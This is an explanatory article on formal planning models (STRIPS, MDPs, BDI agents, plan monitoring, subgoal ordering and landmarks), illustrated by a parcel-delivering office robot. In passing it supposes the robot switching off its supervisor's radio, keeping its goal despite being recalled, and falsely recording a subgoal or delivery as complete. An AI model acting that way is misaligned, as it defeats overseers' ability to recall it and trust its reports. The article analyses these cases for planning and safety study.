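# Formal models of sequential planning and subgoal decomposition in AI agents

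## States, actions, goals and subgoals

Sequential planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to robotics in about 1966 and the wish to make a wheeled robot act on its own. Planning programs have since been used in freight logistics, space missions and video games. A distant goal usually takes many actions to reach, and an agent gets there through intermediate goals, each of which makes the next one reachable. Formal models of planning define what counts as an action, a goal and a solution. They also help researchers study a question relevant to AI safety, which is why a planner with a simple goal may adopt intermediate goals that nobody requested.

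The models share a small vocabulary. An agent is whatever chooses the actions. A state is a model's complete description of the world at one moment. An action is something the agent can do that may change the state, and a transition is the change from one state to the next. A goal is a condition the agent tries to bring about. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, meant to achieve a goal from a given starting state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state or to each history of states and actions. An agent uses a world model to predict which state follows an action.

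A state is complete only relative to the facts the modeller chose to include, and no plan can depend on a fact the modeller left out.

### The office robot

A robot holding a parcel stands in the hall of an office building. It must put the parcel on a desk in a locked office, and the key is in the mail room.

The direct route between the hall and the mail room runs past a stack of files, which the robot knocks over if it takes that route in either direction. A detour through a back corridor avoids the files but takes one extra action each way. The robot can also restack the files from the hall. It carries a radio through which a supervisor may call it back, and it can switch the radio off.

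### A classical planning problem

The simplest model in use is the classical planning problem. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) gives the standard definition as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of propositions, called atoms, each of which is either true or false. A is the set of actions, I is the initial state, and G is the set of atoms that must be true at the end. A state is the set of atoms that are true in it, so any atom missing from the set is false.

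Eleven atoms are enough to describe the office robot's states. Four give the robot's place (hall, back corridor, mail room, office). The other seven are "key in mail room", "robot has key", "door unlocked", "robot holds parcel", "parcel on desk", "files stacked" and "radio on". The initial state contains five atoms: the robot is in the hall, the key is in the mail room, the robot holds the parcel, the files are stacked and the radio is on. The goal condition contains only "parcel on desk", so every state with the parcel on the desk satisfies it, whether or not the files are stacked or the radio is on.

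Each action comes with three lists. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it; its add list and delete list contain the facts that it makes true and false. Two of the robot's actions look like this in full:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go directly to the mail room | robot in hall | robot in mail room | robot in hall; files stacked |
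| Unlock the office door | robot in hall; robot has key | door unlocked | nothing |

An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if all its preconditions are in *s*. The next state is then *s′* = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) ∖ del(*a*), which is the old state with the added facts put in and then the deleted facts removed. All other facts stay the same. A sequence of actions solves the problem if each action is applicable when its turn comes and the last state contains all of G.

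The shortest solution has six actions. The radio stays on throughout, and the other facts change as follows:

| Action | Robot | Key | Door | Parcel | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | hall | mail room | locked | with robot | stacked |
| 1. Go directly to the mail room | mail room | mail room | locked | with robot | fallen |
| 2. Take the key | mail room | with robot | locked | with robot | fallen |
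| 3. Return directly to the hall | hall | with robot | locked | with robot | fallen |
| 4. Unlock the office door | hall | with robot | unlocked | with robot | fallen |
| 5. Enter the office | office | with robot | unlocked | with robot | fallen |
| 6. Put the parcel on the desk | office | with robot | unlocked | on desk | fallen |

Two longer plans also solve the problem. The robot can take the detour both ways, which takes eight actions, and the files never fall. Or it can go directly and restack the files when it returns to the hall, which takes seven actions and leaves the files stacked at the end, though they lie on the floor for part of the time. All three plans are solutions by the definition above, so to rank them, modellers usually assign a cost to each action. In their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) set the cost at 1 where none is specified,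 so the shortest plan has the lowest total cost. If each direct passage cost more than 2 and every other action still cost 1, the detour plan would have the lowest total cost.

Eleven atoms allow 2,048 sets of facts, of which only 128 put the robot, the key and the parcel in exactly one place each. The rest describe impossible situations, such as a robot in two rooms at once, but no sequence of correctly written actions reaches them from a valid initial state. Real problems are far larger. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the single action of loading a container onto a truck has 45 million versions. In general, deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

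Much of that difficulty comes from the delete lists. As Aiello and Georgievski note, if actions delete nothing and no precondition requires a fact to be false, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists. Without deletions, the robot in the example would be in the hall and the mail room at once, with the key in hand and the files still standing. Actions would only add facts, so no action could make another's preconditions false.

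The notation comes from STRIPS, a problem solver that Nilsson and Fikes were building for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute (*STRIPS*, 1970). An earlier system needed a separate axiom for each thing an action leaves unchanged, such as the positions of objects when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes listed only what an action changes and assumed that everything else stays the same. Their version used a theorem prover and formulas of first-order logic, which later researchers simplified to the true-or-false atoms above. Most planners today read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues designed for a planning competition so that different programs could work on the same problems (*PDDL*, 1998). PDDL writes a deleted fact as a negated effect, such as "not files stacked", instead of putting it in a delete list, but the meaning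 is the same.

The textbook lists the assumptions that make the model simple: the world has finitely many states and changes only when the agent acts, every action has exactly one outcome, the agent always knows the current state, and time has no duration. Ghallab and colleagues concede that few if any real environments meet all of these assumptions, but they argue that the model is much easier to build and use than its alternatives, and that its errors may be tolerable where they are rare and mild. The model's actions are also coarse. "Open the door" is one step in a classical plan, but a physical robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull. The definition of a solution does not cover what happens when the world departs from the model in mid-plan, which is a question about execution.

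### Chance, rewards and discounting

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action can have more than one possible outcome. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s′*. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*) is a number that measures how good it is to take *a* in *s*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

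That condition is less restrictive than it looks, because a modeller can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In the office, a state in which the robot has restacked the files is identical to one in which they never fell. A modeller who cares about the difference can add an atom, "files have fallen at some time", or use a temporal logic to state the requirement over the whole sequence of states.

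The agent in an MDP looks for a policy with the highest expected return. The return from time *t* is the sum of the rewards from then on, each weighted by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Murphy gives two reasons for using a discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it makes early rewards count for more than late ones. At γ = 0, the agent considers only its next reward. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends after the current step. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes this as a fixed risk, at every step, of permanently entering a "death" state without reward. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.99 suits an agent that expects to continue for about 100 steps.

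Suppose the office robot receives a reward of 1 for putting the parcel on the desk and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.99. In the six-action plan, the reward comes with the sixth action and is worth 0.99⁵, about 0.951. Restacking the files on the way lowers this to 0.941, and the detour lowers it to 0.932. The differences are tiny, but an agent that maximises return compares plans only by their return, so it takes the direct route and leaves the files on the floor. With γ = 1 the three plans would tie, so the preference for the short plan comes entirely from the discounting.

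Now suppose that the robot's gripper fumbles the key one time in ten, leaving it where it was, and that any action whose preconditions fail leaves the state unchanged. The fixed sequence of six actions then succeeds only nine times in ten. After a fumble, the robot goes back to the hall, fails to unlock the door and never delivers the parcel, so the expected return falls to about 0.856. Under a policy with the rule "in the mail room without the key, take the key", the robot tries again, and the expected return is about 0.950. This is the main reason the solution of an MDP is a policy and not a list of actions.

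An MDP thus adds probabilities to the classical problem and replaces the yes-or-no goal with a quantity that the agent can have more or less of. It can also represent events that the robot does not cause. The classical version cannot include the supervisor's call, because nothing happens there unless the robot acts, but in an MDP each transition can include a small chance that the call comes. Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe the STRIPS notation as a compact way of writing an MDP in which every transition is certain. The classical form also breaks each state into facts and each action into preconditions and effects, which a bare table of transition probabilities does not. Much of what follows about subgoals depends on that breakdown.

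In both models the transitions belong to the environment, and the agent may or may not know them. If it has a world model, it can try out a plan in prediction before it acts. If it has none, it can still learn a policy from the rewards that follow its actions, which is the business of reinforcement learning. A world model can also be wrong. If the robot's own model leaves out the effect of the direct route on the files, the robot will predict a tidy hall and the files will fall anyway. (Nilsson and Fikes used "world model" differently, for the description of a single state. The sense here is the predictive one.)

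### Final goals and subgoals

Within the model, a final goal is what the agent tries to bring about for its own sake. For the office robot, that is "parcel on desk". A subgoal is a condition the agent tries to bring about in order to achieve another goal. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a person who wants milk. To drink it they must drive to the store, to drive they must be inside the car, and to be inside the car they must open its door.

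The preconditions of the office robot's actions form the same kind of chain. Putting the parcel on the desk requires the robot to be in the office. Entering requires an unlocked door, unlocking requires the key, and taking the key requires a trip to the mail room. STRIPS generated its subgoals this way. It looked for an action whose effects would bring the goal closer, and if that action's preconditions did not yet hold, it tried to achieve them next. In the robot's plan, "have the key" and "door unlocked" are subgoals, and "parcel on desk" completes the final goal. Delivering the parcel may well be a subgoal for the person who sent the robot, perhaps because someone has to sign what is in it, but the model covers nothing after the delivery.

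A subgoal is instrumental if the agent pursues it only because it helps to achieve a further goal. "Have the key" is instrumental because the robot would have no reason to fetch the key if it found the office door open. An explicit order to collect the key would change that, since the robot would then have to collect it even if the door were open.

The definitions of the classical problem and the MDP do not include instrumental subgoals. "Have the key" is not part of the robot's goal condition, and the robot earns no reward for it. The person who set the task specified only a parcel and a desk, and the robot needs to go to the mail room because the door is locked.

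## When a plan counts as executed

A classical plan solves its problem if each action is applicable when its turn comes and the goal holds in the last state. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) calls a plan executable if it meets the first condition and valid if it meets both. An executable plan produces exactly one sequence of states from a given start, so a program can check both conditions by working through the plan once.

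VAL, one such program, was written for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It tests the first action's preconditions in the initial state, applies the action's effects, and then does the same for the next action in the resulting state. Suppose we remove "take the key" from the six-action office plan. The robot goes to the mail room and comes back, and both moves pass the test. Unlocking the door requires "robot in hall" and "robot has key", but only the first is in the state, so the plan fails at that step.

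VAL can also advise on how to repair a plan. Here it advises making "robot has key" true before the robot unlocks the door. If a precondition has many parts, the advice covers only the false ones. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose complicated starting condition fails only because the machine is switched off. The advice doesn't specify which action should make the missing fact true, and working that out is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch.

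Removing the last action of the office plan instead leaves a five-action plan that is executable but invalid, because the robot ends up in the office with the parcel still in its gripper.

Some definitions do not require a plan to be executable. In *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues treat an action with unmet preconditions as leaving the state unchanged, and accept any plan that ends in a goal state. Suppose the office plan begins with an extra "unlock the office door", before the robot has the key. VAL rejects this plan at its first step. Under the looser definition, the extra action does nothing and the other six deliver the parcel, so the plan is a solution. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues have adventure games in mind, where trying a locked door usually does the player no harm. The stricter rule is safer for a robot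 that may break the handle when it tries a locked door.

When actions take time, a check at the start and end of each action can miss a failure. Howey and colleagues used VAL on operations plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum. Solar power raised the charge and the lander's activities lowered it, so the charge could be sufficient at both ends of an interval but fall below the minimum in between. VAL therefore calculates the charge as a function of time and checks when it crosses the minimum.

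### Actions with uncertain outcomes

When an action can have several outcomes, the same plan can reach the goal in one run and miss it in another. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) defines three standards for this case, using models that list each action's possible outcomes without probabilities. *Planning Based on Model Checking* (Nau, 2012) recommends such models when accurate probabilities are not available.

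- A weak solution reaches the goal in at least one possible run.
- A strong solution reaches it in every possible run.
- A strong cyclic solution reaches it in every fair run. A run is fair if it does not go round a loop forever when some outcome would lead out of the loop.

The office robot's clumsy gripper shows how weak, strong cyclic and strong solutions differ. If a fumbled key drops through a floor grating, some runs deliver the parcel and others end with the key out of reach, so a policy of fetching the key is only a weak solution. If the key instead stays on its hook after a fumble, the robot tries again. The policy is still not strong, because the robot could fumble forever, but that run is unfair and all the others deliver the parcel, so the policy is strong cyclic. A strong solution needs a route that doesn't depend on chance, such as asking a porter in the hall who always unlocks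 the office on request.

The search method depends on the kind of solution. To find a strong solution, a planner works backwards from the goal states, marking a state as solved once some action there leads only to solved states. "Take the key" never passes this test because it may leave the robot in the same state. For a weak solution, an action needs only one outcome in a solved state. For a strong cyclic solution, the planner starts with every applicable action in every state, then removes actions that may lead to a state where no useful action remains and states from which the goal can't be reached.

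Fairness is an assumption about the world. It is harmless if the robot fumbles one attempt in ten, because the chance of ten fumbles in a row is one in ten billion. But if the gripper is broken, every attempt fails, and the robot will keep reaching for the key until its battery runs out.

### Monitoring a plan while it runs

A validator checks a plan against a model, and the model may be wrong. In 1977 John McCarthy argued that nobody can list every condition under which an action has its intended effects. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, concludes that an agent should keep checking whether its plan is still valid and the best one available, and replan if it is not. Most unexpected events in the real world have nothing to do with the task, so the agent cannot stop for every one. To tell which ones matter, it needs a record of the facts that the rest of the plan depends on.

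One such record is a set of causal links. A causal link states that one action produces a fact that a later action needs, so the fact must stay true in between. In the office plan, a link runs from "take the key" to "unlock the office door" and protects "robot has key". If the robot drops the key in the corridor, the broken link reveals the problem before the robot reaches the door. *Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems* (Levine, 2012) presents a program that extracts causal links from a plan in advance and checks them during execution.

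The triangle table is older. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, used it for plans that STRIPS produced. The table shows which facts each action adds, how long they last and which later actions need them. From it the robot can read off, for any point in the plan, the set of facts that must hold if the remaining actions are to reach the goal. Fikes and colleagues call this set a kernel. Fritz points out that a kernel is what results from working backwards from the goal: at each action, take out the facts the action adds and put in its preconditions. For the office plan, the kernels are:

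| Facts that must hold | Next action |
|---|---|
| parcel on desk | none: the goal is achieved |
| robot in office; robot holds parcel | Put the parcel on the desk |
| robot in hall; door unlocked; robot holds parcel | Enter the office |
| robot in hall; robot has key; robot holds parcel | Unlock the office door |
| robot in mail room; robot has key; robot holds parcel | Return directly to the hall |
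| robot in mail room; key in mail room; robot holds parcel | Take the key |
| robot in hall; key in mail room; robot holds parcel | Go directly to the mail room |

PLANEX, the program that carried out these plans, reads the kernels from the top before every action. It takes the first one that holds in the current state and executes the action beside it. If none holds, the plan has failed and the robot must replan. As Fikes (1971) describes in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, PLANEX thus executes only the part of the plan still needed for the task. It also repeats actions that did not work. If the robot fumbles the key, the kernel for "take the key" still holds, so the robot tries again. Fritz warns that if the model includes an effect that an action never has, PLANEX can repeat the action forever.

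Neither the files nor the radio appears in any row of the table. A robot that watches only its kernels will react to a lost key but ignore the fallen files, because no later action needs the files to be standing.

The same reasoning works for plans that leave the order of some actions open. In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011) work backwards from the goal through such a plan to find the conditions under which it can still succeed.

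### Agents that hold intentions

When none of PLANEX's kernels holds, another program has to find a new plan. A more independent agent, such as one described by the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, must also decide whether to keep the goal. In this model, beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are outcomes it would like, and intentions are goals it has committed to. The model draws on a 1987 book by the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions help an agent with limited time to think because they rule out most alternatives before it has to consider them.

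Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formally defined commitment in 1990. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is false now, has the goal that *p* be true later, and will not drop that goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* can never be true. If the robot fumbles the key, it therefore keeps the goal of delivering the parcel, but it can drop that goal if it learns that a fire has destroyed the parcel.

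Cohen and Levesque also define a version in which the agent may drop the goal when it believes that a stated reason for it no longer holds. Under the plain definition, the robot has no ground to stop when the supervisor calls it back, because the parcel is undelivered and delivery is still possible. Under the other version, if the stated reason is that the supervisor wants the parcel delivered, the robot may drop the goal if the call leads it to believe this is no longer true.

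BDI programming languages represent goals in two forms. A declarative goal describes a state to reach, such as "parcel on desk", and it is achieved when that state holds. A procedural goal is a plan to run, and it is finished when the last step is. Khan and Lespérance, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)*, explain that a declarative goal separates the success of the goal from the success of the plan, so that the agent can notice a failure and try something else. A robot with only a procedure might fumble the key, go through the remaining motions and count the job as done. (Other formalisms set other tests: a task hierarchy also restricts which procedures may serve a task, an option ends by a rule of its own, and a temporal formula applies to a whole sequence of states.)

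Several models give goals a life cycle. James Harland and colleagues (2014) define rules by which an agent adopts, suspends, resumes, drops or aborts a goal. Leask, Alechina and Logan object in *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* that these rules rely on an unspecified deliberation function, so the model does not determine when a goal should be suspended or dropped.

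Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, propose a cycle for a robot's goals that runs from "formulated" to "finished". They distinguish the external fact that a robot is at a waypoint from the internal fact that it has finished the goal of being there. The robot marks a goal as finished when the plan has run to its end and its monitor has flagged no notable events, so the mark is only as reliable as the monitor.

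Leask and colleagues' own model, GROVE, replaces the unspecified function with a calculation. In every cycle, the agent updates its beliefs and goals and works out which sequences of future steps are executable given those beliefs. It then takes the first action of a sequence it prefers. A goal counts as achieved exactly when the agent believes it to be true. The goals for the next cycle are

*G′* = ((*G* ∪ *G*⁺) ∖ *G*⁻) ∖ *B′*

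where *G*⁺ and *G*⁻ are the goals that users or other agents ask it to adopt and to drop, and *B′* is the set of facts it now believes. A plan in GROVE can contain subgoals as well as actions, and each action carries a list of the goals it serves. The office robot's "take the key" would serve both "door unlocked" and "parcel on desk".

Khan and Lespérance consider whether an agent can carry out several intentions together. In their example, an agent has one green, one blue, one yellow and one red block, and can stack blocks but never unstack them. It wants a green block on any block that is not yellow, and a blue block on any block that is not red. A typical BDI program may choose "blue on green" for one goal and "green on blue" for the other. Each plan is executable when the agent adopts it, but carrying out either one makes the other impossible. Green on red and blue on yellow would have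 achieved both goals. To prevent such conflicts, Khan and Lespérance rank the goals and go down the list, keeping each goal that is consistent with those already kept and with what the agent knows.

They also formalize what makes a subgoal instrumental by tying it to its parent. To adopt a subgoal ψ for a goal φ, the agent adds the combined goal "ψ and φ". When it drops φ, it drops every goal that implies φ, including the combined one. If the supervisor cancels the delivery, for example, the robot no longer has the goal of unlocking the office.

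### Luck and deviant causal chains

Suppose a cleaner unlocks the office while the robot is in the mail room and has not yet taken the key. The subgoal "door unlocked" is now true without any action by the robot. In GROVE, the subgoal counts as achieved as soon as the robot believes the door is unlocked. Leask and colleagues allow for goals that come true "serendipitously", through a spontaneous change in the environment, or "inadvertently", through a step the agent took for some other purpose.

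PLANEX does less well. The robot is in the mail room without the key, so the highest kernel that holds is the one for "take the key". The robot takes a key it no longer needs, and the kernel for "enter the office" holds only once the robot is back in the hall. If the cleaner had come before the robot left the hall, PLANEX would have sent it straight into the office. Fritz therefore credits the method with discovering "some serendipities". A policy for every possible state would discover all of them, but Fritz notes that its size can grow exponentially with the number of facts in the model.

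GROVE can count a subgoal as achieved even when the agent got there by luck, because programmers may not write later steps that depend on side effects of the plan for achieving that subgoal. The plan "get the door unlocked, then enter the office" breaks this rule. To enter, the robot must also be in the hall, and it is there only because the usual way of unlocking the door ends there. If the cleaner unlocked the door instead, the robot would be in the wrong room. The plan needs "be in the hall" as a separate subgoal.

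The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a harder case in 1973. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the result he had in mind, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Davidson also discusses a man who shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

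Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending an action excludes the climber's case. It requires the agent to believe, just before acting, that it is about to do the action, and the climber had no such belief. The gunman did believe he was about to fire, and the deviation in his case comes later, between the shot and the death.

Like the gunman, the office robot can succeed in a way it didn't plan. It is trying to get the door open. It takes the direct route to the mail room, the files fall, and the crash brings a clerk out of the office, who leaves the door open. GROVE treats this like the cleaner's visit because it tests goals only against the agent's current beliefs. A procedural test gives the opposite answer because the robot never unlocked the door.

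Even the two tests together can miss a deviant chain. Suppose the robot turns the key in a jammed lock, and the jolt shakes the latch loose. The robot has carried out every planned action and the door is open. A more detailed model, with an atom such as "bolt withdrawn", would distinguish this from normal unlocking, but the same problem could then arise within the finer steps. Whether this matters depends on what the verdict is used for. How the door opened is irrelevant to the person waiting for the parcel, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the robot can open the next door, because the recorded success is misleading evidence of that.

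### Completion checks in language-model agents

Agents built on language models often write their subgoals in ordinary language, so a program needs a way to decide when one is complete. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) uses preconditions and postconditions. Language models propose three subgoals at a time to a reinforcement-learning agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A language model has already extracted each subgoal's postconditions from a paper about the game and part of its code. After every step, a rule-based tracker compares a text description of the scene with the previous one and lists what has appeared, disappeared or changed in number. If the changes match a subgoal's postconditions, the tracker marks that subgoal as achieved.

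Unlike GROVE, which checks the present state, the tracker looks for changes. A subgoal that was already true when the plan began produces no change, so the tracker does not count it. The tracker also does not test what caused a change. The player sees only a small part of the map, so a table can "appear" because the player has walked towards it. A reliable postcondition for placing a table would also have to include the loss of the wood used.

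Fan and colleagues give the agent an extra reward the first time it achieves each subgoal in a plan. After a million training steps, the full system scored 17.6% on Crafter's measure of success across 22 tasks. It scored 16.1% without the extra reward and 15.5% when every repetition was rewarded. They attribute the 15.5% score to the agent departing from the best policy. The full system's lead over these two versions is only one to two standard deviations.

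When nobody has written postconditions, another language model can judge whether a plan was executed. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate judges for several questions about an agent's goal, plan and actions (GPA), including whether the result satisfies the user's goal and whether the agent's actions followed its stated plan. These two answers can differ because an agent may follow a bad plan faithfully or reach the goal by a route it never planned.

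On 59 records of agents answering research questions, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked, or 95%. A single judge that handled everything found at most 154. The 95% does not account for false alarms, and the judges' overall agreement with human ratings was 73%. The method also needs an explicit plan, so Jia and colleagues could not judge adherence for a coding agent whose records contained none.

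Under the definitions above, a false report of completion can go unnoticed until a later step fails. Suppose the office robot fumbles the key but records "robot has key". It returns to the hall, because every fact that step needs appears to hold, and the mistake is discovered only when the door will not open. Even then, if the robot runs PLANEX and trusts its own record, it tries the lock again and again, because the kernel for "unlock the office door" still appears to hold. It will not go back for the key until something corrects the false belief.

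In Fan and colleagues' system, a false match would reward the agent for a subgoal it had not completed and raise that subgoal's recorded success rate. This would also affect later plans, because the planner gives priority to subgoals with high success rates.

False reports about the last step are harder to catch. If the robot drops the parcel beside the desk and records "parcel on desk", no later action depends on that fact, so no precondition fails. The robot stops, and the mistake goes unnoticed until somebody looks at the desk.

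## Splitting a goal into ordered subgoals

Besides marking progress through a plan, subgoals make the plan easier to find. Suppose an agent has three possible actions at every step and needs twelve steps to reach its goal. There are 3¹² = 531,441 possible twelve-step sequences. If the planner knows which conditions to reach after the fourth and eighth steps, it can search for three four-step sequences separately. Each search has 3⁴ = 81 candidates, for a total of 243.

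This saving depends on the planner being able to solve each stretch without undoing the one before, however it solved that one. If it can't, it may have to go back, reach the first subgoal in a different way and try the second stretch again. In the worst case, it tries every combination of the three stretches, which is 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441 candidates, and saves nothing. Even when the planner never has to go back, the combined plan may be longer than necessary, because the shortest route to the goal need not pass through the chosen subgoals.

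### When one subgoal undoes another

The assumption fails in the Sussman anomaly, a small problem that Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s. Blocks A and B sit on a surface, and block C sits on A. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which gives two obvious subgoals. The table shows what happens if a planner takes the shortest route to one subgoal, then to the other, and then re-achieves any subgoal it has undone.

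| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to table | B onto C | C to table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to table | C to table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to table | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

If the planner starts with "A on B", it achieves that subgoal in two moves but must then take A off again before it can move B. If it starts with "B on C", it achieves that subgoal in one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, and the planner must dismantle the stack to reach it. The shortest plan switches between the subgoals. It clears A, which only "A on B" requires, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

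In the 1980s, Richard Korf classified sets of subgoals by how they interfere. Subgoals are independent if a planner can achieve them in any order. With four blocks on the table, "A on B" and "C on D" are independent because the planner can build either stack without disturbing the other. Subgoals are serialisable if there is an order in which the planner can always achieve them without undoing an earlier one. The office robot's "have the key", "door unlocked" and "parcel on desk" are serialisable in that order, since the robot never has to give up the key or lock the door again. If no such order exists, the subgoals are non-serialisable.

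Sussman's two subgoals are non-serialisable, although the shortest plan achieves "B on C" and then "A on B" without undoing either. That order works only if the agent moves C off A before putting B on C, which the subgoal "B on C" does not require. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that a planner needs to know how to achieve each subgoal as well as the order.

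In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) argues that the difficulty comes from the choice of subgoals, not from the blocks themselves. If the planner adds "C on the table" as a first subgoal, it can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything.

In Rubik's Cube, the natural subgoals are to put the small cubes in place one by one, but all the published solutions that Korf knew of move some of them out of place again along the way. The number of small cubes in place also doesn't measure progress. Korf searched all 3,674,160 states of the 2 × 2 × 2 cube and found that the average state is 8.76 moves from the solution. States that looked almost solved, by the number of small cubes in place or by any of three similar counts, were on average more than 8.76 moves away.

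Rubik's Cube has serialisable subgoals in a trivial sense, because getting one move closer to the solution never needs undoing. But Korf knew of no way to recognise a state that is one move closer without exhaustive search, so these subgoals save no work.

### Macro-operators

Korf's remedy was macro-operators, fixed sequences of actions that a planner treats as single actions. A macro may undo earlier subgoals while it runs, as long as it restores them by the end and achieves one more.

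The Eight Puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. In the solved state, the gap is in the centre and tile 1 is in the top left corner. Suppose the gap is already in the centre, but tile 1 is in the middle of the top row. A four-move macro puts it right:

1. The tile to the left of the centre slides right into the gap.
2. The tile in the top left corner slides down.
3. Tile 1 slides left into the corner.
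4. The tile in the centre slides up.

The first move takes the gap out of the centre, which undoes the planner's first subgoal. The fourth move brings the gap back, and the planner ends with two subgoals achieved.

Korf's program stores one macro for each tile and each position that tile might be in. For the Eight Puzzle, 35 macros cover all 181,440 states, and the program solves any of them without search, in about 40 moves on average. For the full Rubik's Cube, 238 macros cover about 4 × 10¹⁹ states. The table stays small because its size is the sum of the macro counts for the separate subgoals, whereas the number of states is the product of those counts.

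The solutions are longer than necessary, averaging 27 moves on the 2 × 2 × 2 cube, about three times the shortest possible. The method also requires that an action's effect on one piece not depend on the positions of pieces later in the order. Bylander (1992) proved in *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* that checking whether a problem suits the method is PSPACE-complete, and so as hard in general as planning itself.

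### Landmarks

Korf chose the subgoals by hand. A planner can find some subgoals automatically by looking for landmarks, which are conditions that must hold at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Facts in the initial state and the goal are trivially landmarks, so the useful ones are those that must hold in between.

Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, also define orders between landmarks. Two of them matter most here:

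- A greedy necessary order from X to Y means that X must hold immediately before Y first becomes true.
- A reasonable order from X to Y means that an agent which achieves Y first will have to undo Y to get X, and then achieve Y again.

Reasonable orders resolve the Sussman anomaly. "A clear" is a landmark because the agent cannot move A until nothing is on it. If the agent puts B on C while C is still on A, it must take B off again to clear A, so it is reasonable to clear A first. By the same reasoning, it is reasonable to put B on C before putting A on B. Following these orders gives the three-move plan.

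Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so Hoffmann and colleagues use a faster method that may miss some landmarks. It works backwards from the goal. For each landmark candidate, it finds the actions that could achieve the candidate earliest, and any precondition that all of them share becomes a new candidate. It estimates which actions come earliest using a relaxed version of the problem in which actions delete no facts.

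The program then checks each candidate fact by removing every action that adds it, ignoring all delete lists and testing whether the goal is still reachable. If the goal is unreachable, the fact is a landmark, because a goal that cannot be reached without deletions cannot be reached with them either. The test takes only polynomial time because it ignores deletions.

For the office robot, the search starts from "parcel on desk" and follows the familiar chain of preconditions back to the mail room. From the desk back to the key, only one action can add each fact, so all of that action's preconditions become candidates. Apart from facts that are true at the start, the landmarks are therefore, in order:

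robot in mail room → robot has key → door unlocked → robot in office → parcel on desk

The check confirms that "robot has key" is a landmark. Without the action "take the key", the robot can reach the hall, the corridor and the mail room, but the door stays locked and the parcel never reaches the desk. "Robot in back corridor" fails the check because the direct route avoids the corridor. Landmarks apply to all plans, unlike PLANEX's kernels, which also came from working backwards but describe what one particular plan needs.

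Ignoring deletions discards information. In the relaxed problem the robot is still "in the hall" after it has gone to the mail room, so it never needs to walk back, and five actions suffice instead of six. The orders recover part of this information. "Robot in hall" and "robot has key" must both hold immediately before the door is first unlocked, so the robot has to bring the key back to the hall. *Relevance Score* (2024) notes that a planner could keep more information by adding compound facts to the model, but the model then grows exponentially with the size of the compounds, so landmark methods often leave them out.

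Some landmarks aren't worth pursuing. If the back corridor were closed, every plan would knock over the files, so "files on the floor" would be a landmark even though no action requires the files to be there. Lin Zhu and Robert Givan proposed in 2003 that planners should seek only causal landmarks, which are facts that some action in every plan requires as a precondition, and treat the others as accidental effects.

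### How planners use landmarks

Hoffmann and colleagues used landmarks to divide the problem. Their program finds the landmarks that have no unachieved predecessors and runs an ordinary planner to reach any one of them. It then removes that landmark from the set and repeats the process from the new state. When no landmarks are left, it runs the planner on the original goal, in case the plan so far has undone part of it.

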